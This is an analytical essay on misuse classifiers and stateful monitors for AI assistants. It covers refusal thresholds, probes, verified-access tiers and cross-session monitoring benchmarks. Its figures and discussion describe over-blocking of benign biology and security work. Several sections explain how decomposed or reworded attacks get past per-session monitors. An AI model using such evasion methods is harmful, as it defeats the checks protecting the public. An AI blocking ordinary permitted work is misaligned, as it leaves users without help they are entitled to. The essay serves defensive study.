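A provider can set the threshold according to how many refusals it will accept. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) sets it so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat. For 100,000 ordinary conversations, this means refusing the 100 with the highest scores. This method fixes the refusal rate for ordinary users in advance. How much misuse the classifier catches then depends on how well its scores separate misuse from ordinary use.

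When a conversation exceeds the threshold, the provider can refuse, cut off an answer partway through, send the conversation to a human reviewer or act against the account. Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, passes blocked requests to a less capable model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. In a 2025 safety plan, Anthropic also describes running more powerful classifiers offline, where speed matters less because no user is waiting.

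A misuse score differs from a topic label. A school question about how vaccines work and a request for help with a biological weapon are both about biology, but only the second breaks the policy. Topic labels can still save money. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI uses a fast topic classifier to find conversations about biology and runs a more expensive check only on those. Anthropic's cheap first check looks for signs of misuse instead. A topic filter is probably easier to get right, since annotators agree more about topic than about purpose, but it also sends all harmless biology homework to the second check.

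A misuse classifier mainly checks whether a conversation contains a kind of help that the policy forbids. This is easier to see in the text than what the user wants, which the classifier does not have to work out.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's first version of this system used one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that the system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals, and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

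Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier". It first assesses the prompt, then checks the answer in batches as the model writes it. Each check includes the prompt, because an answer can look harmless without it. The new classifier cost 50% more to run than the old pair, so the team looked for a cheap way to decide which exchanges needed it.

Their solution was a linear probe, which uses numbers that the assistant has already computed. For every token (a word or part of one), a language model produces thousands of internal values, called activations. The probe combines them by logistic regression, as Jones and Klinkner did with their measures of query pairs:

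*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* the learned weights, *b* a constant and σ the function that turns the sum into a probability. The probe adds almost no computation. In training, the team averaged the sums over 16 consecutive tokens so that one odd word could not flag a whole answer. In use, the probe keeps a running average.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, a second classifier built from the small language model Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's score. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is −0.25, which is below a threshold of 0, so the answer would continue. The combination works better than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

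The team ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. For every million exchanges, that is about 55,000 second checks and 500 flagged for refusal, so the second stage cleared more than 99% of the exchanges it checked.

| System | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Refusal rate |
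|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the lower cost. If the old pair still added about 24% to the cost of running a model, the final system would add less than 1%.

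The improvement in refusals is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073%. Both intermediate systems also refused less than the final one. Most of the fall from 0.38% therefore seems to have come from something other than the new design, such as better training data or a different threshold.

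The attempts in the table came from paid testers who tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A weakness counted as serious if one technique got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give. The final system had the lowest rate, but its single weakness is too little evidence to rank it above the previous system. At the previous system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce one weakness or none about half the time. The three newer systems combined had eight weaknesses in about 993,000 attempts, less than half the old system's rate, which is better evidence that reading the prompt and answer together helps.

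### Dual-use requests

Some legitimate work requires the same help as an attack. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen they want to protect against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure drop sharply. A classifier could interpret a request about either correctly and still be unable to determine what the user would do with the answer.

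In cyber security, Anthropic deals with this by sorting activities into four categories. Its policy for Fable 5 includes the following:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
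| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow |

Anthropic writes that legitimate and harmful high-risk work differ in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". A conversation rarely contains proof of either, so the policy blocks the activity for everyone. This makes the classifier's task manageable, but the classifier doesn't determine the user's purpose.

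In its report on Fable 5.1, a later version, Anthropic defines false positives as uses that "the classifier is not intended to block". By that definition, blocking a penetration tester who has a signed contract is not a false positive, because the policy required the block. A provider can therefore report a low false-positive rate while refusing a lot of legitimate work.

### Refused work and missed misuse

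Anthropic also sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are likely to be benign, so that fewer harmful ones get through. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The effect is strongest in biology. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, including everyday questions about symptoms and lab results. In August 2026 it reported that a new classifier had reduced the number of biology queries redirected to a weaker model by about 85%. The developers had rewritten the classifier's constitution (its written rules) to describe benign uses in detail, asked experts to comment, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Anthropic said Fable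 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

The 85% figure counts all fallbacks, whether or not they were mistakes. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but gives no figure for how much it misses.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that Fable 5 fell back in under 5% of sessions at launch, across all subjects. That figure includes correct blocks, so the share of sessions with a wrongful block must be lower. The Fable 5 figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05% for Constitutional Classifiers++, which counts single exchanges and covers only weapons of mass destruction.

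An average like this doesn't show which users the errors affect. If 1% of exchanges concerned biology and every refusal fell among them, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would mean that the system refused 5% of biology exchanges. Refusals are likely to be somewhat concentrated, because Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their other classifiers did.

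There is less evidence about harmful requests that receive an answer. The Hacker News reports that Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-turn requests an outside tester sent it about planning cyberattacks, writing exploits and avoiding defences. This is a strong result for harmful requests that stand alone, but it doesn't cover a project divided into requests that each look ordinary.

People can disagree about what counts as a missed case, as they soon did over Fable 5. Amazon researchers found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that demonstrated how to exploit one. After learning of this, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June 2026, three days after the launch, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that the work was routine defence,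 inside the safety margin. It nevertheless trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging.

Moving a threshold always trades missed misuse against false positives, but a better model can reduce both. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones. That result concerns the assistant's own behaviour, and a separate monitor can still flag harmless requests. Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that its safeguards might flag legitimate activity as cyber misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but still trigger more often than those of Opus 5, a less capable model.

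None of these figures measures the share of real misuse that gets through. Testers can count the classifier's misses because they know which of their own requests are harmful, but in live traffic nobody has a reason to review a conversation that the classifier didn't flag.

How much over-blocking is acceptable depends on the alternative. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic would not have released Fable 5 without strict classifiers, so users would have had the weaker model all of the time instead of 5% of the time. This is a good defence of falling back to the weaker model, even for biologists, who lost nothing they had before. It is a weaker defence of outright refusals, which leave the user without an answer.

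### What a stated purpose is worth

Users often explain themselves when a classifier blocks their work. A penetration tester might write that the client has agreed to the test. The explanation is evidence of honesty only if honest users are more likely to give it than dishonest ones.

Suppose that 60% of genuine testers and 50% of attackers say they have permission. The claim then multiplies the odds of misuse by 50/60, or 0.83, so odds of 1 to 100 become 1 to 120. If the claim reliably got users an answer, both groups would soon make it almost every time, and this ratio would approach 1. Relying on stated purposes therefore makes them less informative.

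An admission of harmful intent is much better evidence, because honest users have little reason to make one. Anthropic bans requests with stated malicious intent, even from security professionals it has approved. Some admissions will be jokes or lines from a novel, but few innocent users write them in the middle of a technical request. Screening for admissions finds only people who are careless or candid about what they are doing.

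An assistant can use a person's stated purpose to decide what to provide, even if it doesn't believe them. If someone says they want to repair a flaw in their software, the assistant can supply the repair and leave out a working attack. This gives an honest user what they asked for without handing the attack to a dishonest one. It doesn't help a tester whose job is to show that the attack works.

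### Verified access

For those users, providers have begun to check who is asking. According to SecurityBrief, OpenAI argued in April 2026 that access to cyber tools should depend on who is using them, how they are being used, and what signals of trust are available. At the time, OpenAI was opening its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, while Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access to its most capable cyber model, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

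Both companies now have tiers. The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated in October 2026, and OpenAI's description of its programme, Daybreak.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main checks | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID, plus registration details for organisations; description of the work; account security | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities |
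| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Evidence of security testing work, background checks on staff | Penetration testing, writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | In-depth review with the US government | Testing critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | For individuals, an identity check and a physical security key | Fewer refusals of defensive work on some models |
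| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval and stronger verification | Fewer refusals on more models, and access to specialised cyber models |

Approval does not remove every safeguard. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage in all tiers. OpenAI says that members of its Blue tier get the same safeguards as everyone else on its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Reduced refusals are off by default, so an administrator has to enable them for particular users or projects.

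Verification is better evidence than a stated purpose because it is harder to fake. An attacker would have to obtain a passport or a registered company and, for Anthropic's Red Team tier, also proof such as a testing accreditation or a redacted report. Misuse is presumably rarer among people who pass these checks, so a provider can accept weaker evidence of innocence in each conversation. The provider also knows whom to hold responsible. Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data by default, partly so that it can look for misuse after approval.

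A verified identity still leaves several things unknown:

- **Permission for a particular test.** An in-house team applying for Red Team access must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The provider relies on that confirmation, and a real professional can exceed what the client agreed to. OpenAI's policy forbids work "in excess of granted authorization", but a conversation may not show where the authorisation ends.
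- **Who is at the keyboard.** A colleague or a thief can use an approved account. Physical keys and short-lived passwords for software reduce this risk.
- **Where the results go.** Anthropic considers whether an applicant's capabilities could be diverted, whether someone could compel access, and whether the work is ultimately for military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. All three can be a problem when the applicant is exactly who they claim to be.

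The checks also exclude honest people. Neither company normally lets individuals apply for the tier that covers penetration testing, so a skilled freelancer without a company may be unable to get access. Anthropic said in *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, an earlier description of its programme, that it expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake and to keep blocking some legitimate work by approved users.

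### What one conversation cannot contain

No such programme exists for careers advisers, and the cyber classifiers would not help to distinguish a careers adviser from an employment fraudster. Anthropic excludes fraud without malware from the scope of these classifiers and uses separate ones for some kinds of it.

Even a very good fraud classifier would have to score the adviser and the fraudster the same if both pasted in a plausible work history and asked for a cover letter. Checking the user's passport would make fraud less likely, but it would not show whether the applicant exists.

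The evidence that could distinguish the two users, such as a work history that changes between letters, is spread over several conversations. Both users start a new chat for each document, which is normal, and some of the evidence does not exist until the applicant has a job.

To use that evidence, a provider has to keep the letter until there is something to compare it with. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that Anthropic retains data from Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, for 30 days, partly to catch abuse that spans several requests. Anthropic keeps some data longer, but if nothing about the letter prompted that and the employer took six weeks to hire, the letter would be deleted before the applicant started work.

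## Monitoring one account across many conversations

A provider needs a stateful monitor, which keeps information from earlier conversations, to compare a letter with what comes later. It is mainly meant to deal with decomposition, where no single request reveals the whole project. Most people bring work to an assistant one piece at a time, so a fraud can look like a series of ordinary requests even if nobody split it up to hide it.

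*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) split 253 harmful tasks into about six pieces each and showed the pieces, one at a time, to three guard models, which are small classifiers that label text as safe or unsafe. They labelled about 97% of the pieces safe. Many of these labels may be correct, because the harm comes from combining the pieces.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, give the employment schemes that OpenAI disclosed as a real example of decomposition.

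### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose that one account in 10,000 belongs to an employment fraudster, so the odds before reading anything are 1 to 9,999. An account then sends five requests, each three times as likely to come from a fraudster as from an innocent user. If the requests are independent, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 3 for each one:

1 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243

The odds are now 243 to 9,999, a probability of about 2.4%. Nine such requests in total would raise it to 66%. A monitor that assessed each request separately would never put the probability above 0.03%.

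Requests with a likelihood ratio of 1 add nothing, however many of them the monitor reads.

"Independent" here means that, within each group of users, sending one of the requests makes the others no more or less likely. Requests from one account rarely meet this condition. A careers adviser who asks for one cover letter will probably ask for another the next day, so the fifth request adds little evidence to the first. Suppose a fraudster is three times as likely as other users to request the first letter, but only 1.2 times as likely to request each later one, given the earlier requests. After five letters, the combined ratio is 3 × 1.2⁴, or about 6.2, and the probability of fraud is 0.06%. Multiplying by 3 for every letter would instead give 2.4%, greatly overstating the probability that a busy adviser is a fraudster.

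Dependence can also make evidence stronger. Suppose one cover letter lists five years of nursing for an applicant, and another lists software testing for the same applicant over the same years. Each letter alone would be about as common in advisers' accounts as in fraudsters', so its ratio is about 1. But if contradictory pairs are 50 times as common in fraudsters' accounts as in advisers', the pair has a ratio of 50. A monitor that stored only a score for each letter would multiply 1 by 1 and get 1. To detect the contradiction, it has to keep the text, or at least the name and work history.

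### Four kinds of memory

Monitors differ in what they retain from earlier prompts when a new one arrives. Suppose an account sends 400 prompts over several months, and the two contradictory letters are the 60th and the 395th.

In the simplest design, the monitor judges each session alone and then discards the text. The provider flags an account if any of its sessions gets a bad verdict. This takes few resources, but the monitor can't compare the two letters if they came in different sessions. False alarms also accumulate over many sessions.

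A rolling window keeps the most recent prompts. When a new prompt arrives, the monitor adds it, drops the oldest and reads what remains. If the window holds 30 prompts, the first letter has been dropped by the 90th prompt, long before the second arrives. A larger window would keep the first letter longer. Brown and colleagues assumed room for about 30 prompts of 1,000 tokens each, but many current models can read a million tokens, enough for about 1,000 such prompts.

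A bounded buffer keeps the most suspicious prompts, however old they are. In the version that Brown and colleagues tested, a classifier scores each prompt for harmfulness, and the buffer holds the account's 30 highest-scoring prompts. A second model reads them in order, from most to least suspicious, and decides whether the user is harmful. But the classifier has to choose what to keep before anyone knows which prompts will matter. Both cover letters look ordinary, so questions about murders in a detective novel could easily displace them.

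In the last design, the monitor gives one model the full log, with every prompt from every session in order. The log is certain to contain both letters, but the model has to detect the conflict between them among 398 other prompts. Rereading the log after each new prompt would mean processing 80,200 prompts in total, compared with fewer than 12,000 for a buffer of 30. The provider could avoid much of this work by reusing earlier computation or checking less often.

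### Tests within one conversation

A monitor's memory is easiest to test within a single conversation, where nobody has to link sessions. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) simulated 582 conversations in which a user split a harmful task into pieces, and 583 innocent ones. They allowed each monitor to flag at most 10% of the innocent conversations. A monitor that read only the assistant's current message caught 78% of the harmful tasks, while one that read the whole conversation so far caught 96%, though it often flagged them too early.

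Those two monitors also had different instructions. A third monitor read the whole conversation but, like the first, rated only the assistant's current action. It caught 94%, so most of the improvement seems to have come from the extra context.

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) found a similar advantage on 750 conversations written by people. A monitor that accumulated signs of risk during a conversation had an AUC of 0.919, against 0.695 for Llama Guard 3, an open guard model from Meta. The difference reflects training as well as memory, because the first monitor's training was designed for conversations that gradually become riskier.

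### A buffer for each user

Brown and colleagues built a set of tests, called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, that goes beyond single conversations. They started from WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, and had GPT-4.1 rewrite the questions to be more harmful. They kept a question only if several strong models agreed on the answer, a safety-trained Claude model refused to give it, and weaker models usually got it wrong. Only 50 biology questions passed. Splitting these questions into parts often produced answers that models had refused to give when asked directly.

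To test monitors, the researchers had a small model split two sets of questions into pieces: the refused questions and the original WMDP questions, which leading models almost always answer. They labelled every piece of a refused question harmful and every piece of an original question innocent.

These labels record where a piece came from, which may have little to do with whether it is harmful. A harmless question about cell biology is labeled harmful if it was part of a refused question. The innocent pieces also concern hazardous subjects, so they are probably harder to separate from the harmful ones than everyday requests for recipes and holiday plans would be.

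The table gives the AUC for Llama Guard 3 on single prompts. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to make a model answer something it would normally refuse.

| Version of Llama Guard 3 | Pieces of split-up questions | Jailbreaks |
|---|---:|---:|
| As released | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| After further training | 0.76 | 0.89 |

At first, the classifier was only slightly better than guessing on split-up questions. Brown and colleagues then trained it on 20% of the prompts, so it had seen examples from the same sources as the test. Even then, it would rank a harmful piece below an innocent one in about a quarter of pairs.

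To test the memory, the researchers simulated users with 10 to 400 earlier prompts. Innocent users had only innocent prompts, while harmful users had a mixture of innocent and harmful ones. The trained classifier chose up to 30 prompts for the buffer, and a second model judged the user from those. When the second model was Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, AUC rose from 0.71 for classifying single prompts to 0.86 for classifying users. With the trained Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Brown and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model's greater ability to learn from the text it is given.

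The gain from 0.71 to 0.86 doesn't show that the model worked out how the pieces fitted together. Judging a user from several prompts is easier than judging one prompt, because random errors partly cancel. If the scores followed bell curves of equal spread and the errors were independent, averaging the scores of four prompts from each user would raise an AUC of 0.71 to about 0.87. That assumes all four of a harmful user's prompts are harmful, and real errors are unlikely to be independent. I would still most like to see a comparison with a simple average.

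### Why precision falls when harmful prompts are rare

A fraudster may use the same account for ordinary work, so only a small share of its prompts may serve the fraud. A monitor that checks prompts one at a time loses precision quickly as that share falls. When 1 in 10 of a harmful user's prompts was harmful, and the monitor had to catch 90% of them, its precision was 15.6%. At 1 in 100 it was 1.5%, and at 1 in 4,000 it was close to zero.

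The lower base rate causes this. The first of those figures implies that it flagged about 54% of innocent prompts to catch 90% of the harmful ones. At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 prompts are harmful, it would catch 90 and wrongly flag about 490. If only 10 are harmful, it would catch 9 and wrongly flag about 540, a precision of 1.6%, which is close to the published figure.

Rarity also affects what a memory contains. The table shows the average number of harmful prompts that would reach the second model from an account with 400 prompts. It assumes the harmful prompts are evenly spread through the account, scores follow bell curves of equal width, and the classifier has an AUC of 0.76 on single prompts.

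| Harmful prompts in the account | Among the latest 30 | Among the 30 highest scores |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 | 15 | 27 |
| 40 | 3 | 11 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

The buffer does better than the window in every row. But in the last row, the second model typically receives only one of the four harmful prompts, along with 29 harmless ones that happened to score highly, so it can't identify how the four fit together.

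Brown and colleagues report more encouraging results for the buffer, whose precision at 90% recall stayed between 13% and 19% as the harmful share of prompts fell from 1 in 10 to 1 in 4,000. But at 1 in 4,000, even a user with 400 prompts would average only 0.1 harmful prompts, so most "harmful" users would have sent none. Unless those tests used much longer histories, the monitor could only have reached 90% recall by flagging nearly everyone. Its precision would then mostly reflect the share of harmful users in the test.

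Raising recall to 99% hardly changed the buffer's precision, which fits this explanation. The paper's false-positive rate column doesn't help settle the question, because its figures are 1 minus precision. Whatever the explanation, more than 80% of the users flagged in these tests were innocent. The tests also assume that each user uses only one account.

### Comparing three designs on the same attacks

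Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, compared three of the four designs using a benchmark called CSTM-Bench, released in April 2026. Each scenario is a series of sessions with an AI agent that has a particular job, such as customer support or code review, and a short written policy on what it may do. The benchmark has two sets of 54 scenarios, each made up of:

- 26 attacks, with 22 to 40 messages each, of which about four on average carry part of the attack;
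- 14 ordinary innocent scenarios;
- 14 difficult innocent scenarios, which resemble attacks but stay within the policy. In some of them, a long run of routine approvals ends with one more request for approval.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the final judgment in all three designs. The per-session judge read each session separately and flagged the scenario if any session broke the policy. The full-log monitor read all the messages in order and gave one verdict.

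The third design used a buffer that held up to 50 messages. A language model first wrote examples of messages that complied with the agent's policy. Software converted these examples and each new message into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. A message entered the buffer if it was further from the typical compliant message than 90% of the examples were. Claude then read the buffer, starting with the most unusual message.

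The per-session judge caught every attack in the original set, so a stateful monitor could not catch any that it missed. For the second set, Azarafrooz had a stronger model reword the flagged sessions, trying up to six times to get each one past the judge. This worked for 90 of the 113 sessions. The innocent scenarios stayed the same.

| Design | Original attacks caught (of 26) | Reworded attacks caught (of 26) | False alarms, ordinary (of 14) | False alarms, difficult (of 14) |
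|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Per-session judge | 26 | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Full log | 23 | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| Buffer | 25 | 19 | 0 | 3 |

The buffer caught the most reworded attacks and raised the fewest false alarms on difficult innocent cases. The judge caught all the original attacks, but it also raised 12 false alarms in 28 innocent scenarios. A small error rate per session can produce this many. The innocent scenarios averaged about 17 sessions, so an independent error rate of 1.4% per session would be enough to cause false alarms in 3 of the 14 ordinary scenarios.

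The reworded set doesn't consist entirely of attacks in which every session looks innocent. The judge still caught 14 of them, so only 12 had no suspicious session left. (The paper's text gives 14 as the number fully cleared, but this conflicts with its results.) Separating the two groups, using the paper's lists of missed attacks, changes the picture:

| Design | A session still looked suspicious (14 attacks) | Every session looked innocent (12 attacks) |
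|---|---:|---:|
| Per-session judge | 14 | 0 |
| Full log | 8 | 5 |
| Buffer | 13 | 6 |

The judge scores zero on these 12 attacks by definition, because they are the ones it missed. A provider most needs memory for these attacks, but the buffer caught only one more of them than the full-log monitor did, and both missed about half. Most of the buffer's overall lead came from the other 14 attacks, where the full-log monitor missed six that the judge could recognise from a single session.

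### Why reading everything did not win

The full-log monitor had all the information the other two had, so an ideal reasoner with the full log would have done at least as well. The logs also fit in Claude's context window, and the longest filled less than 15% of it.

Azarafrooz blames dilution by routine messages. After the rewording, a typical log consisted mostly of messages that looked like ordinary work, with a few odd ones among them. When asked for one verdict on the whole log, the model tended to classify it as a normal workload. An ideal monitor would give the routine messages a likelihood ratio of 1 and ignore them, but a language model may treat a large amount of normal activity as evidence against misuse. The per-session judge avoids this problem by considering each session separately, and the buffer reduces it by removing many of the routine messages first.

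This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The buffer changed the order of the messages as well as their number, putting the most unusual ones first. It also came with its own instructions to the model, which Azarafrooz acknowledges might account for some of the improvement. Giving the full-log monitor similar instructions, or the same messages sorted by how unusual they were, would help separate these effects.

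The experiment also didn't test what happens when a buffer fills up. No attack had more than 40 messages and the buffer had 50 places, so it never had to discard an attack message to make room. A rolling window of 50 messages would also have kept the full log. The results support filtering out routine messages, but they give little evidence about which old messages to discard from an account with thousands.

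A buffer may not save as much computation as its size suggests. A full log grows only at the end, so the provider can reuse most of the work from the previous reading. A buffer sorted by suspicion changes order when a new message enters near the top. In this test, on average, only about 44% of the buffer could be reused from one message to the next.

### How much weight the results can bear

The samples are small. On the reworded attacks, the buffer caught seven that the full log missed, and the full log caught one that the buffer missed. If the two designs were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 7% of the time. The absence of false alarms in 14 ordinary scenarios is weak evidence that false alarms are rare. A monitor that wrongly flagged 19% of such accounts would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 14. Azarafrooz says readers should treat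 all the figures as directional.

All the traffic was synthetic, and the attacks followed templates that Azarafrooz wrote. Claude models did both the judging and the rewording, so another company's model might not miss the same attacks. The instructions were first drafts, and better ones could change the ranking. Azarafrooz works for Intrinsec AI, a security company, and designed both the benchmark and the buffer that did best on it. The two sets of scenarios are public, so others can check the result, but the paper was released without the buffer's code.

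In a separate test, Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, found that a buffer of 20 messages caught 72.0% of attacks, against 44.6% for judging each session alone. Two studies with different attacks and models have therefore found that some memory is better than none when a project runs across sessions. Neither shows that a buffer is the best form of memory for real traffic.

### Remembering what is related

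All of these buffers select messages one at a time, by how suspicious or unusual each looks. This can work when the pieces of a project are slightly odd on their own, but it is a poor way to find the two contradictory cover letters, because neither looks odd until someone compares them.

A provider could instead look for earlier prompts related to the new one. When the second letter arrives, the monitor would retrieve everything the account had sent about the same applicant, and a model would read only those prompts. This would leave out most of the innocent material without requiring the first letter to look suspicious. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea across accounts. Their monitor grouped requests by meaning and sent suspicious groups to a second model. It caught 65.8% of simulated attacks, while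 a monitor without memory caught 55% at the same false-positive rate of 1.47%. The advantage narrowed as innocent traffic grew.

Retrieval depends on the same judgments as dividing a prompt stream into tasks, so it would make the same kinds of mistakes. The monitor will miss the contradiction if it fails to connect the two letters, and if it connects too much, the model will again have to read a long log of mostly innocent work. Even if the monitor matches the letters correctly, the adviser has a possible defence, because the applicant may have worked two jobs at once or the account may have served two people with the same name.

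## Choosing whether to read requests, answers or actions

A provider whose monitor has a memory must also decide what to store in it. For each exchange, it can keep the user's request, the assistant's answer and, if the assistant works as an agent, its actions, such as opening a file or sending an email. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists these sources along with the user's history and background, and notes that a provider may use only some of them because of privacy or cost. Azarafrooz argues that requests matter most, while Isak and Dressman argue for what the assistant produced.

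### The argument for requests

Older security software looks for events, such as a failed login, because it has no earlier evidence to examine. An AI agent receives its instructions in ordinary language, so there is often evidence of what the user wants before the agent acts.

Azarafrooz describes a chain of four stages. The user has a goal (*G*) and sends a request (*R*). The model and its tools carry it out (*E*, for execution), and a log (*L*) records the events. Each stage can lose some evidence about the goal, because a tool may fail, the model may refuse or the log may omit details. For such a chain, a theorem called the data processing inequality gives

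*I*(*G*; *R*) ≥ *I*(*G*; *E*) ≥ *I*(*G*; *L*)

Here *I*(*G*; *R*) is the mutual information between the goal and the request, which measures how much, on average, reading the request reduces uncertainty about the goal. It is 0 if users with different goals send the same requests equally often.

Suppose that half of a group of accounts are fraudulent and that requests correctly indicate whether an account is fraudulent 90% of the time. The uncertainty about each account starts at 1 bit, and reading its requests removes 0.53 bits. If the log reverses what the requests indicated 10% of the time, it is right only 82% of the time and removes 0.32 bits. No analysis of the log alone can recover the missing 0.21 bits.

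Requests also arrive first, so a provider can act before the assistant produces anything. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026), a study of hateful picture stories that users build over several prompts, found that a monitor reading the accumulated requests had high recall and very few false positives, and could stop a story before the next picture was generated. A monitor that reads answers has to delay them or let the user see the first part. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the monitor cannot take that part back.

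### What the inequality assumes

The inequality holds only if the goal affects the later stages through the request alone. *Reverse Data-Processing Theorems and Computational Second Laws* (Buscemi, 2016) shows that inequalities of this kind hold exactly when a system has no external memory. An AI agent often has one in the user's own files. For example, a user might ask an agent to sort a folder of documents that contains payslips for six different people. The request is ordinary, but the folder is evidence of fraud because the user's goal shaped its contents directly.

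The inference also fails when a harmful instruction reaches the agent through a web page or an email instead of the user's request. In these cases, Pramod and colleagues found that judging the agent's actions worked far better than judging the content of the conversation.

Sun and colleagues use the same inequality but treat actions differently. In their analysis, draft answers, summaries and the model's internal activations add no evidence about who will combine several answers, because the provider computes them all from the requests. A trustworthy record of what happened when a tool ran can add evidence, as can a verified identity or proof of authorisation, because none of these comes from the requests alone. Their approach seems better for agents that work in a user's files or on a company's network.

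The theorem also assumes an ideal reader with unlimited computing power. If a user pastes in 400 lines of code and asks an agent to run it, an ideal reader could work out from the text what the code will do, but a real monitor may learn more from a list of the files the code changed. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define usable information as what a particular reader can extract, and under this definition processing can create it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) makes a similar argument about readers with limited computing power. Azarafrooz's own experiment illustrates the gap between ideal and real readers, since the monitor that read the full log caught fewer attacks than the one that read a selection from it.

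Even for an ideal reader, the inequality only ranks individual stages. It doesn't justify a provider discarding the lower-ranked ones, because requests and logs together contain at least as much information as requests alone.

The inequality also doesn't guarantee that requests contain much information. Users can invent a reason for a request, and if fraudsters and honest users send much the same requests, *I*(*G*; *R*) is close to 0. A monitor can then learn little from requests, even though *I*(*G*; *R*) is still at least as large as the later terms in the chain.

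### When the answer matters more than the goal

A provider may care more about what a user has received than about what the user wants. *One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same series of requests can be safe if the assistant gives general advice and harmful if it supplies the missing details. In that case, the relevant chain runs from the request to the answer to what the user has obtained, and the same inequality favours reading answers because they are closer to the end of the chain.

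Shen and colleagues built a monitor, TurnGate, that checks each answer before the user sees it. It is designed to block the first answer that, combined with earlier ones, would give the user enough information to cause harm. They tested TurnGate and general-purpose models that they had not trained for the task on conversations about chemistry and cyber security. The combined score in the table reflects both how well a monitor leaves innocent conversations alone and how well it stops harmful ones at the right point, with partial credit for stopping early.

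| Monitor | Reads | Innocent conversations left alone | Harmful conversations missed | Combined score |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2, untrained | Requests only | 65% | 41% | 0.516 |
| GPT-5.2, untrained | Requests and answers | 83% | 79% | 0.288 |
| TurnGate, trained | Requests and answers | 83% | 18% | 0.699 |

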